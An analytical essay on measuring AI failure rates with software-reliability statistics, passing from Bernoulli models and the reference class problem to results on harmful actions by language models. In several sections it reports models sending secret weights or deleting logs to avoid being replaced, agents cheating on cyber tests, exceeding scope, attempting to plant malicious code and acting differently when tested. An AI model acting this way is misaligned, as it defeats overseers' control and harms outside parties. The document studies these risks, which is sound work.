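The mathematical complaint depends on what "failure rate" means. In reliability theory, the term often refers to the probability density of a failure at time t, divided by the probability of surviving until t. This requires failure times to have a smooth distribution, which software can easily violate. An engineer may know that a program will fail at midnight on a certain date if it fails at all, or may think there is some chance that it has no faults and will never fail. In both cases, some of the probability is concentrated on a single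 outcome, called a point mass, and Singpurwalla discusses the need for models that include point masses. A rate that only counts failures per task needs no density, so it is still meaningful in these cases, though point masses make it a poor guide to when failures will happen.

His claim that the rate is personal is partly right. Last year's failure rate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because the banking program's code determines whether it crashes at a balance of zero, and the bank's records show how many customers had a zero balance. But to predict next year's rate, an engineer has to estimate how many customers will have a zero balance, and two engineers with the same records can reasonably give different estimates.

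Some defenders of software statistics accept much of this. Ladkin and colleagues describe a game in which people guess the number of orange Smarties in a jar. The number is fixed, but each player can still have a credence about it. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise calls probability "an interpretation, not an inherence". On that view, software failure rates are no worse than other probabilities for being personal.

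*Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a post on the same mailing list, contains a blunter objection: a program misbehaves every time the circumstances that trigger a bug occur, so it is the larger system that fails, and it makes no sense to speak of the software's reliability. The objection is correct about where the randomness lies, but a bank can only use its program with real customers, and it needs to know how often the program and customers together will produce a failure.

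### The counter and the leap day

Daniels and Tudor doubt that the Bernoulli model fits most real programs. They mainly dispute its assumption that the failure probability is the same on every run, and they give several counterexamples. They also agree with DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software under which engineers may not convert a program's assurance level into a failure rate.

In one example, a program adds 1 to a stored counter each time it runs. The counter can't go higher than 65,535, so on the 65,536th run it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong output. An assessor who had watched 65,535 clean runs would have 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 22,000, but the next run would be certain to fail.

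The claimed limit is true of the long-run average, since the program fails once in every 65,536 runs. It is a mistake to apply that average to the next run, because whether a run fails depends on how many runs came before it. The trials are therefore not independent, and the model does not apply.

In another example, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

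Littlewood and Strigini call this a "textbook mistake" in the use of statistics. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, its testers have to sample from all the dates on which people will use it. A tester who sets the program's clock to random dates would have a 95% chance of testing 29 February at least once within about 4,400 tests. Ladkin agrees that the date is an input and adds that all future dates lie outside the range the assessor has observed. He sees no basis for confidence about them if past behaviour is the only evidence.

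He responds to the example of the counter by objecting that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. If engineers reset the program's memory before each run, every trial starts from the same state and the counter never gets near its limit. This response works if the program also resets its memory in real use. If it doesn't, the tests find no failures because they leave out the condition that causes them.

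The other option is to treat everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial, with the whole sequence of inputs as x. A fault that builds up within a session is then part of that trial. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who does this for an operating system with 100 million hours of failure-free use. Each session's exact input sequence has almost certainly occurred only once, and they do not see how the client could show that those same sequences will occur again.

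This condition is stricter than the mathematics requires. The derivation of 3/p needs future sessions to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but no particular session has to recur. The number of trials does fall sharply, however. If sessions last 1,000 hours, 100 million hours of use amount to 100,000 trials.

Daniels and Tudor also compare running one copy of a program for a million hours with running a million copies for an hour each. They think the two tests provide different evidence, while Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. Ladkin is right if each trial starts from the same state, but not if something builds up during use. For example, a million one-hour sessions with an AI agent provide little evidence about what it will do in its hundredth hour on a single project, because its input by then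 includes a long record of its earlier work.

Similar inputs can make trials dependent even when a program stores no state. Bishop gives experimental and theoretical evidence that the inputs on which a program fails can form connected regions. In a system whose inputs change gradually, such as one that reads a temperature, the probability of failure then depends on how close the current input is to such a region. Suppose testers run three million tasks on an AI agent, but the tasks come in 3,000 groups of 1,000 near-copies, and the agent fails on either all or none of each group. The testers then have only 3,000 independent trials. If the agent never fails, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million they wanted to show.

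The leap day is a case of misuse, because the model would have worked if testers had sampled the dates properly. The counter and the groups of near-copies are problems of validity, because the trials as described are not independent. Redefining the trials can fix this but leaves fewer of them. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish both misuse and invalidity from a lack of evidence, which prevents tests from confirming the targets for aircraft.

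### Sizewell B and the case for modest targets

Littlewood and Strigini's main example of successful use is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England whose primary protection system relies on software. The target was a failure probability of at most one in a thousand demands, and engineers eventually used statistical testing to demonstrate this with high confidence. By the formula, 99% confidence would take about 4,600 demands without a failure.

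The two assumptions are also plausible for reactor protection. A year may pass between demands, so one outcome should not affect the next. Littlewood and Strigini see good arguments that the failure probability stays roughly constant for some time. Ladkin and Littlewood add that many such systems return to a fixed initial state after each use.

The target could be this modest because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. If two systems each failed independently on one demand in a thousand, both would fail together on one in a million. But it is risky to assume that two programs fail independently. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by that of a second model monitoring it makes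 the same risky assumption.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on sound development, including mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. They point to nearly 30 years in which no aircraft was lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a vague statistical argument. The argument also depends on what counts as a failure. According to Daniels and Tudor, the software in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements made it push the aircraft's nose down after a sensor failed.

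### The reference class problem

A failure rate depends on the reference class, just as a man's probability of living to 80 does. Ladkin gives the starker example of a healthy 60-year-old man about to take two steps forward. His probability of dying is close to 1 if he is on the parapet of a 50-storey building and tiny if he is in his own garden, so it has no single value until his location is specified.

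Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A fixed policy has a failure rate only relative to a distribution of inputs. For example, if a coding agent deletes data in 1% of the tasks where it comes across an administrator's password, and in no others, its overall failure rate depends on how often it comes across one.

| Customer | Share of tasks with a password | Failure rate per task |
|---|---|---|
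| A | one in 10,000 | one in a million |
| B | one in 10 | one in a thousand |

The developer's average over both customers falls between their two rates and depends on how many tasks each sends. All three rates describe the same weights, so a claim of one in a million is incomplete until the developer says which use it applies to.

The class of inputs has to be broad enough for an assessor to estimate the failure rate and close enough to the intended use for the rate to be relevant. A class containing a single input x, on which the failure rate is q(x), is too narrow because the assessor would have to know what happens on that input, and the purpose of a failure rate is to do without this knowledge.

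A small change in the input distribution can also make a low failure rate much higher. If a share e of the traffic shifts to new inputs, the failure rate can rise by as much as e, because the model may fail on every new input. To apply a one-in-a-million claim to a new use based on test results alone, an assessor therefore has to know that all but about a millionth of the new traffic follows the old distribution.

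*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes how one particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records usually leave out maintenance, so they may show no failures. If the combination occurs in one in a thousand uses at a new customer, the software fails in one in a thousand uses, even though the rest of the input distribution is the same.

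The assessor may not even know what the inputs are. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A language model's input is text, so it is at least on record, but any detail of that text could affect the output, including a date or a server name.

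### When the trigger is a reason to act

Now suppose that a coding agent deletes the logs of its own work when it finds evidence that its operator plans to replace it, and that it does so because it represents the deletion as a way to prevent this. Let w be the share of tasks in which such evidence appears, and h the probability that the agent deletes the logs when it does. If it never deletes them otherwise, then

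r = w × h.

If the evidence turns up by accident, independently from task to task and at a constant rate, the Bernoulli model fits. The derivation of 3/p depends only on whether each task fails, not on the cause of the failure. A deliberate choice can therefore have a failure rate in the same sense as the crash at a zero balance.

The assumptions are harder to defend, though. If the operator announces the replacement on a Monday, almost every task may contain evidence of it by Tuesday. The share w could jump from one in a million to nearly 1, and every copy of the agent would have the same reason to act at the same time. This resembles the 29 February fault, except that testers can look up leap days in a calendar but have no list of the reasons a model might act on.

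An agent that keeps notes between tasks raises the same difficulty as the counter. Once it has written down that its operator plans to replace it, every later task includes that note. Testers could erase the notes before each task, but the results would apply only to customers who do the same. If the testers count the agent's whole period of service as one trial, they may have only a handful of trials.

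Someone who wants the logs gone could also supply the reason on purpose by planting a false memo about the replacement, and w would then depend on that person's plans. Ladkin notes that a malicious insider who knew how to switch on a maintenance mode could keep the software out of action almost continually. Daniels and Tudor describe hidden functions that run only under conditions an attacker chooses and that may go unnoticed for years. Ladkin replies that the usual models can handle a hidden function if its trigger occurs randomly, but he concedes that they have difficulties if it does not.

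Reasons can, however, be easier for testers to guess than the trigger of an arbitrary bug. If w is one in a million, about three in three million ordinary tasks will contain the evidence. A tester who suspects that the agent would resist replacement can instead write 300 tasks that all contain it. If the agent leaves the logs alone in all 300, the tester has 95% confidence that h is below 1%, and can multiply this limit by an estimate of w. The result covers only the reasons the tester thought to include, and it depends on the agent responding to planted evidence as it would to real evidence.

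## Measured rates of harmful actions by language models

Several groups have given language models an opportunity or a reason to do harm and counted how often the models did it. The published rates range from zero to 74%, and the same model can score 3% in one test and 74% in another. Each rate measures how often a model did harm under the inputs and sampling settings the testers chose and the safeguards they left on.

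### The worst query out of many

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the risk in a large deployment from a small test. They begin with a query's elicitation probability, q(x) in the notation used so far, which is the probability that one output sampled for that query shows a given behaviour. Measuring q(x) distinguishes a query with a 1% chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, which a test that takes a single output per query can't do because both will usually look safe.

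Let f(τ) be the share of queries for which q(x) is higher than a threshold τ. A query drawn at random stays at or below the threshold with probability 1 − f(τ), and n independent queries all do so with probability [1 − f(τ)]ⁿ. Therefore

P(at least one of n queries exceeds τ) = 1 − [1 − f(τ)]ⁿ.

Suppose that for one query in ten million, the model gives a harmful answer more than half the time. Then f(τ) is 0.0000001 at τ = 0.5. A million queries have about a 9.5% chance of including at least one such query, and ten million have about a 63% chance.

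The formula describes a deployment only if the tester measured f(τ) on the distribution that users' queries will come from. Jones and colleagues assume that the two distributions are the same and do not study what happens if they aren't. As with an overall failure rate, a small difference between them can change the result greatly. If one query in 10,000 comes from a new group of users, and a tenth of that group's queries exceed the threshold, f(τ) rises from one in ten million to about one in 100,000. The chance that at least one of a million queries exceeds the threshold then rises from 9.5% to more than 99.99%.

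A query that exceeds the threshold does not always lead to harm, because the software still has to draw an output. If the model gives one output for each of n queries, the probability of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − q(x₁)) × (1 − q(x₂)) × … × (1 − q(xₙ)).

Jones and colleagues use "aggregate risk" to mean the probability of at least one harmful answer across a set of queries. It can be close to 1 even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the aggregate risk is more than 99.99%.

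### Extrapolating from a small test

A thousand test queries can't directly show what the worst query in a million looks like. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the value of q(x) that only one query in n reaches, and use it as their forecast of the highest value among n queries. By the formula for the worst of n queries, the highest value will exceed Q(n) about 63% of the time. They found that Q(n) roughly follows the pattern

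−ln Q(n) = A / nᵈ,

where A and d are positive constants. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of queries, n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | one in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | forecast |

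A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But among a million queries, the worst query would probably get a harmful answer about a third of the time.

The pattern has some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that, after a transformation, the largest values of q(x) follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They estimate the two constants from the ten highest values in the test set, so a few unusual queries can shift the forecast.

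The main experiments covered requests for harmful information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse such work wrote 100,000 queries about each. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most of these experiments, q(x) was the probability of one exact sentence containing the answer, or of a key word within that sentence, so it did not include harmful answers that were worded differently.

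Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest q(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their main method's forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by a factor of much more than 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. The main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Errors in this direction are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. When 1,000 test queries were used to forecast the aggregate risk in up to 500,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 20.

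Only one set of experiments dealt with actions that a model might choose for a reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The experiments used 100,000 different system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a model up as, say, a medical or sales assistant. The probability of the misaligned answer was q(x), and n was the number of system prompts. In some test sets, no system prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. Jones and colleagues used these sets to forecast how often a system prompt would do so, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. The rate is therefore the share of system prompts under which the model would pick the misaligned answer to a written question. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers might not reflect what a model does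 on more open-ended prompts.

The method can also miss a rare trigger that has nothing in common with the test queries. The coding agent described earlier always fails on one kind of task, which makes up a millionth of its traffic. A thousand test tasks would almost certainly include none of that kind, so the ten highest values would all come from ordinary tasks and the forecast for a million tasks could be tiny. Yet a million tasks have a 63% chance of including at least one with a q(x) of 1. The same problem would arise with a model that does harm only when it comes across a particular reason to. Extrapolation works if the worst queries are more extreme versions of the ones in the test, and Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set.

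### Doing harm to keep a goal

In some tests, the model is given a reason to do harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) give a model a goal that it can keep only by doing something harmful. In one scenario, the model can avoid ten minutes offline by sending secret model weights to an unauthorised outsider. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 scenarios, and tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

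For 94 of the conflicts, they built a simulated office mailbox with eight messages. The model plays an assistant that can read the mail and take actions, such as sending a message or changing a setting. The messages describe the threat to the goal, the harmful action that would remove it and a harmless action that the model could take instead. There were three environments:

In the explicit environment, the messages are already open and a note names the harmful action as the only way to keep the goal.

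In the inference environment, the messages are open but there is no note, so the model has to work out which action would keep the goal.

(c) In the retrieval environment, the model also has to find and open the messages.

Each environment had 1,880 runs, or 20 per conflict, at temperature 0.7 with no top-p cut-off. Another model judged how each run ended. A run resolves the conflict if it ends with either the harmful action or a refusal, so

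P(harmful action) = P(resolved) × P(harmful, given resolved).

In the explicit environment, this is 0.768 × 0.590 = 0.453.

| Environment | Resolved | Harmful share of resolved runs | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| Inference | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| Retrieval | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% |

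The harmful share gives more weight to conflicts that the model resolved more often, while every other column weights the 94 conflicts equally. A different mix of goals and harms would therefore give different figures even for the same model.

The model refused in only 13% of the retrieval runs, less often than in the other two environments, so the 2.8% rate of harm does not mean that it usually refused. Most runs were unresolved, meaning that the model neither did the harm nor refused. Only 15 of the 1,880 runs hit the length limits, so nearly all the unresolved runs ended because the model took some other final action, such as the harmless one. For 25 of the 94 conflicts, all 20 runs were unresolved, so the harmful share is undefined.

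This makes it hard to predict what a more capable model would do. A model that always found the relevant messages would probably resolve more conflicts. If it resolved all of them and the harmful share stayed at 17.6%, the overall rate of harmful actions would rise from the measured 2.8% to 17.6%. But the 17.6% comes only from runs that reached a resolution, so it may not apply to the others. The overall rate could be anywhere from 2.8%, if every unresolved run became a refusal, to 87%, if every one became a harmful action.

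Among the 94 conflicts studied, the harmful share clearly fell from each environment to the next, but the fall might not extend to other conflicts. When Jaipersaud and Creager treated the goals and harms as samples from a wider set, the 95% intervals for both falls included zero. The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 30 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 25, but on only six of the ten from the inference environment.

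The form of the answer had a large effect too. In a version that put all the facts into a single prompt, the model gave the harmful option a probability of 37.5% when it had to answer with one letter. It chose a harmful action in 47.8% of responses when it could describe its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool. On the conflict about the secret weights, the model gave the letter for the harmful option a probability below 0.1% in all ten versions of the prompt, but all ten written answers and all ten tool calls were harmful. A developer who measured only the letter probabilities could therefore have claimed a low failure rate.

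### Whether the harmful actions were deliberate

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether the model's choices changed with their consequences, using short prompts that offered two lettered options for each of the 252 conflicts. They had already scored the importance of each goal and the severity of each harm by asking the model to compare goals with one another and harms with one another. On these prompts, the model was more likely to choose the harmful option when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe. Together, the two scores explained 56% of the variation in its choices across conflicts that the researchers had left out of the fit.

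Other harmful actions look more like slips. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted either the harmful letter or the refusal letter as the model's answer and then asked the model to act. After the harmful letter, it took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses. After the refusal letter, it still took the harmful action in 71 of 2,520, or 2.8%. Some of these may have been changes of mind, since the instructions allowed the model to reconsider. Either way, a model that chose the refusal letter every time would still act harmfully about 3% of the time in this set-up. A very small probability of choosing the harmful letter therefore doesn't show that the probability of harmful action is as low as one in a million.

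### AISI's tests of cyber agents

AISI has measured much more capable models on cybersecurity tasks, in which agents attack simulated computer networks. It counts an action as cheating if the action is out of scope or against the rules and the model takes it as a shortcut to its goal. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Many ways of breaking a test's rules would harm nobody outside the test.

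Later that month, some agents in an AISI test took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Investigators found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

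| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The overall 8% depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and it had behaved the same way, about 26 would have contained unsanctioned actions.

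The 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs average 0.16 per run, but this isn't the probability that a run contains one, because most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The usual 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 122 runs is roughly 4% to 15%, but it is valid only if runs don't influence each other and all have the same probability of an unsanctioned action.

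The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the agents were told which networks they could attack and that several named systems were out of scope, but not what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because some agents went beyond their scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

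In September 2026, AISI reported simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports contrary results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI then built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings.

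These results can all be correct, since each comes from a different reference class. But they don't show whether Astra generally stays within its authorised scope more or less often than earlier OpenAI models. Even the 0% result only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, about 3 divided by the number of independent cases at 95% confidence.

### From a test to a deployment

Each of these rates is well defined for the runs that produced it. A developer can convert one into a failure rate per task with the earlier formula r = w × h, where h is the measured rate and w is the share of real tasks that contain the tested kind of situation. If an agent does harm in 2.8% of goal conflicts and never otherwise, its failure rate stays below one in a million only if such conflicts arise in fewer than one task in 28,000. At 73.8%, the limit is one task in 738,000.

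None of these tests measured w. The testers wrote conflicts and difficult tasks to see what models would do, and did not choose them in proportion to how often customers send them. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary traffic. They acknowledge that people may adapt their queries to the model or put it to new uses, and past queries would be a poor guide to either.

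The value of h must also carry over to deployment. The deployed agent must have the same weights, sampling settings and kind of interface as the tested one, because a rate measured on multiple-choice answers can be badly wrong for tool calls. The conflicts it meets must resemble the tested ones in their goals, harms and how easily the agent can discover the relevant facts. If the deployed product has classifiers that the testers switched off, its rate of completed harm should be lower, but the tests don't measure by how much. If agents can find and use what other agents have left behind, a developer can't calculate the risk of a million tasks as if the tasks were independent.

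The model must also behave in real use as it did in the test. The instructions for the mailbox runs stated that the organisation, its people and all consequences were fictional. AISI is not certain when the agents in its July incident understood that they were acting in the real world. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, the measured rate could be too high or too low for real use, and repeating the test would not show which.

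## Uncertainty about a model's dispositions

For a fixed policy, either some input would lead the model to deliberately destroy a customer's data or no input would. Nobody knows which, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A probability that such an input exists is a credence about a fixed fact.

Someone who has never worked out the thousandth decimal digit of the square root of 2 can reasonably have a credence of 10% that it is a 7, though a computer could calculate it instantly. Someone assessing a language model is in a similar position but has no such shortcut, and must rely on partial evidence, such as test results, knowledge of how the developer trained the model and the behaviour of similar models.

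### Whether a monthly risk adds up

Suppose an assessor thinks that an AI system has a 5% probability of causing a catastrophe in its first month of operation. The risk over five years depends on what the 5% represents. If each month is an independent trial with a 5% risk, the five-year risk is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But the 5% may instead express doubt about whether the system is dangerous at all. If the assessor is 5% confident that the system will cause a catastrophe as soon as someone switches it on, and 95% confident that it never will, the five-year risk is still 5%. In that case, after one month without a catastrophe, the assessor can conclude that the system is harmless.

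The last column of this table shows one intermediate case, in which an assessor has 10% credence that the system is of a dangerous type. A system of that type has a 50% risk of causing a catastrophe each month.

| Months of operation | Independent 5% risk each month | 5% credence that it is dangerous from the start | 10% credence in a type with a 50% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
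| 2 | 9.8% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 12 | 46% | 5% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% | 10% |

The same arithmetic applies to 60 copies that run for one month each. The total risk is 95% if each copy's risk is independent, but it can be as low as 5% if all the copies share one unknown disposition.

Whether a risk compounds over months depends on whether the months are independent, and neither aleatory nor epistemic uncertainty guarantees that they are. Suppose an installer picks one of 20 configurations at random, and exactly one is dangerous. The pick is a real chance event, but it happens only once, so the risk stays at 5% however long the system runs. Now suppose a model with no randomness gives harmful answers to 1% of all possible questions, scattered so that nobody can tell which. All the uncertainty here is ignorance, but each new question carries a separate 1% risk for the person asking it. After 100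 different questions, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

### What a thousand clean tests show

Test results can change a credence about a disposition, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Suppose an assessor starts with a credence of 5% that a coding agent is of a harmful type, which deliberately destroys data on 1% of tasks. Otherwise the agent never does so. The agent then completes 1,000 test tasks without destroying any data. A harmful agent would manage this with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and a harmless one would certainly manage it. The assessor's new credence that the agent is harmful is

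(0.05 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (0.05 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.0000023,

or about two in a million. This result depends on all of the following assumptions:

- The assessor's starting credence is 5%.
- The agent is either harmless on every task or harmful at a rate of exactly 1%, with no other possibilities.
- The harmful type's rate is 1% on the test tasks as well as in real use, and the outcomes of the tests are independent given the agent's type.
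- The testers notice every harmful action.
- The policy stays fixed, and no task affects a later one.
- The agent behaves in tests as it does in real use, which may be false if it recognises tests.

The starting credence has a fairly small effect. An assessor who started at 50% would end up at 43 in a million, and 293 more clean tests would lower that to two in a million as well. Imperfect detection matters more. If the testers miss a random half of the harmful actions, the final credence is about 350 in a million.

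Doubt about the tests themselves can limit what testing achieves. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that assessors are never certain of their assumptions, and that this should lower their confidence. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests would reveal nothing even if the agent were harmful. The final credence is then about 530 in a million, and further clean tests of the same kind can hardly reduce it.

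The most fragile assumption is the 1% rate. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, discuss a program's "testability", which is roughly the probability that it will fail under test if it has at least one fault. The 1% is the harmful agent's testability. If the true figure is lower, the same 1,000 clean tests provide much less evidence:

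| Harmful type's rate per task | Credence in the harmful type after 1,000 clean tests | Probability of at least one harmful act in the next million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| one in 100 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| one in 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| one in 10,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| one in 100,000 | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| one in a million | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| one in a billion | 5.0% | 0.005% |

Intermediate rates of harm are the most dangerous, because an agent that does harm often would almost certainly have done so in the tests, and one that does harm extremely rarely will probably complete a million tasks without doing any. An assessor can't rule out these intermediate rates by assuming that any harmful agent would do harm more often. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that assessors usually can't demonstrate a minimum failure rate for faulty software,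 because it is hard to show by experiment that something unlikely and never observed is impossible.

### Possibly perfect software

The harmless type in this example resembles a program without faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure. A reactor's shutdown program could therefore be perfect even if it recorded the wrong time in a log. A program is "possibly perfect" if there is some probability that it is perfect, and that probability can change with new evidence.

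This splits a reliability claim into a credence that the program has no faults and a failure rate that applies if it has some. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the resulting formula for n independent uses:

P(no failure in n uses) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ

Here c is the credence that the program has no faults, and f is its failure rate if it has any. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n, so the probability of no failure never drops below c.

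Strigini and Povyakalo illustrate the advantage with a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, engineers could show that its failure rate is no more than about one in 100,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Being 90% sure that the software has no faults would provide at least the same assurance.

The public will also want some protection in case the software has faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an aircraft's software is perfect (c = 0.9), but a faulty version would cause a crash on 1% of flights (f = 0.01). Few people would accept this, even though 90% of such programs would never cause a crash. Flight tests and early service can show that f is probably much lower than 1%. Rushby and colleagues find that if c is above 0.9, the probability of surviving n flights is well above c once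 the aircraft have completed more than a tenth of those flights without failure.

Flight tests before certification might amount to only 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million by 2014. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators at first need only enough evidence to cover about six months of flying by a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. A developer could release an AI agent to more and more customers in the same way, provided the early tasks resemble the later ones.

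### The worst prior an assessor can't rule out

Applying Bayes' theorem requires a complete prior, a starting credence for every possible failure rate. Most assessors can't supply one and may only be able to make a partial statement. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a certain unsafe state is below 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior consistent with such a statement gives the worst result.

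Bishop and colleagues work this out for an assessor who has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y. Before any tests, the worst prior puts a credence of 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and the remaining x on certain failure. Therefore

P(failure on the next use) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

For the robot, this is about 10%, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. To claim a probability below one in a thousand, an assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. To claim one below one in a million, the assessor would need a doubt of less than one in a million, however low the rate y is.

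Tests without failures make a big difference because they are strong evidence against high failure rates. The next table uses results from Bishop and colleagues for an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 500 in a million. It gives the highest probability of failure on the next use, in failures per million. The columns differ in how much of the 99% is confidence that the program has no faults.

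| Clean tests | No credence in perfection | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,495 | 10,445 | 10,245 | 10,045 |
| 100 | 537 | 484 | 278 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 504 | 423 | 189 | 32 |

If the assessor gives any credence to perfection, however small, the figure eventually falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. Otherwise it never falls below 500 in a million, even after a billion clean tests, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a failure rate of exactly that.

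Strigini and Povyakalo require even less from the assessor, who states only c. They show that the worst prior then puts all of the remaining credence on a single value of f. As in the earlier table, this value is intermediate, and it depends on the number of clean tests and how far ahead the prediction goes.

Their method gives these limits for the coding agent if the assessor has a credence of 95% that it is harmless and assumes nothing about its rate of harmful acts if it isn't. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of a harmful act is at most 19 in a million on the next task, 1.3% over the next 1,000 tasks and just under 5% over the next million. About 19,000 clean tests would bring the limit for the next task down to one in a million. The 3/p formula required three million tests for a claim of one in a million because it doesn't use the 95% credence that the agent is harmless.

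After those 19,000 tests, the probability of at least one harmful act in the next million tasks could still be as high as 4.6%. Calculating it from the prior that is worst for the next task would understate the worst case, because that prior puts f at about one in 19,000 and gives only 1.9%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that no prior is the worst in every case and that using the wrong one gives overly optimistic results.

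Some priors are less cautious than they look. For example, an assessor who knows nothing about f might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which implies that a harmful agent would do harm on half of all tasks on average. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of caution deceptive because clean tests quickly rule out most of the harmful agents the prior allows for. After 1,000 clean tests, the assessor would estimate the probability of harm in the next million tasks at about 0.005%, nearly a thousand times lower than the worst case.

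### Whether a model can be possibly perfect

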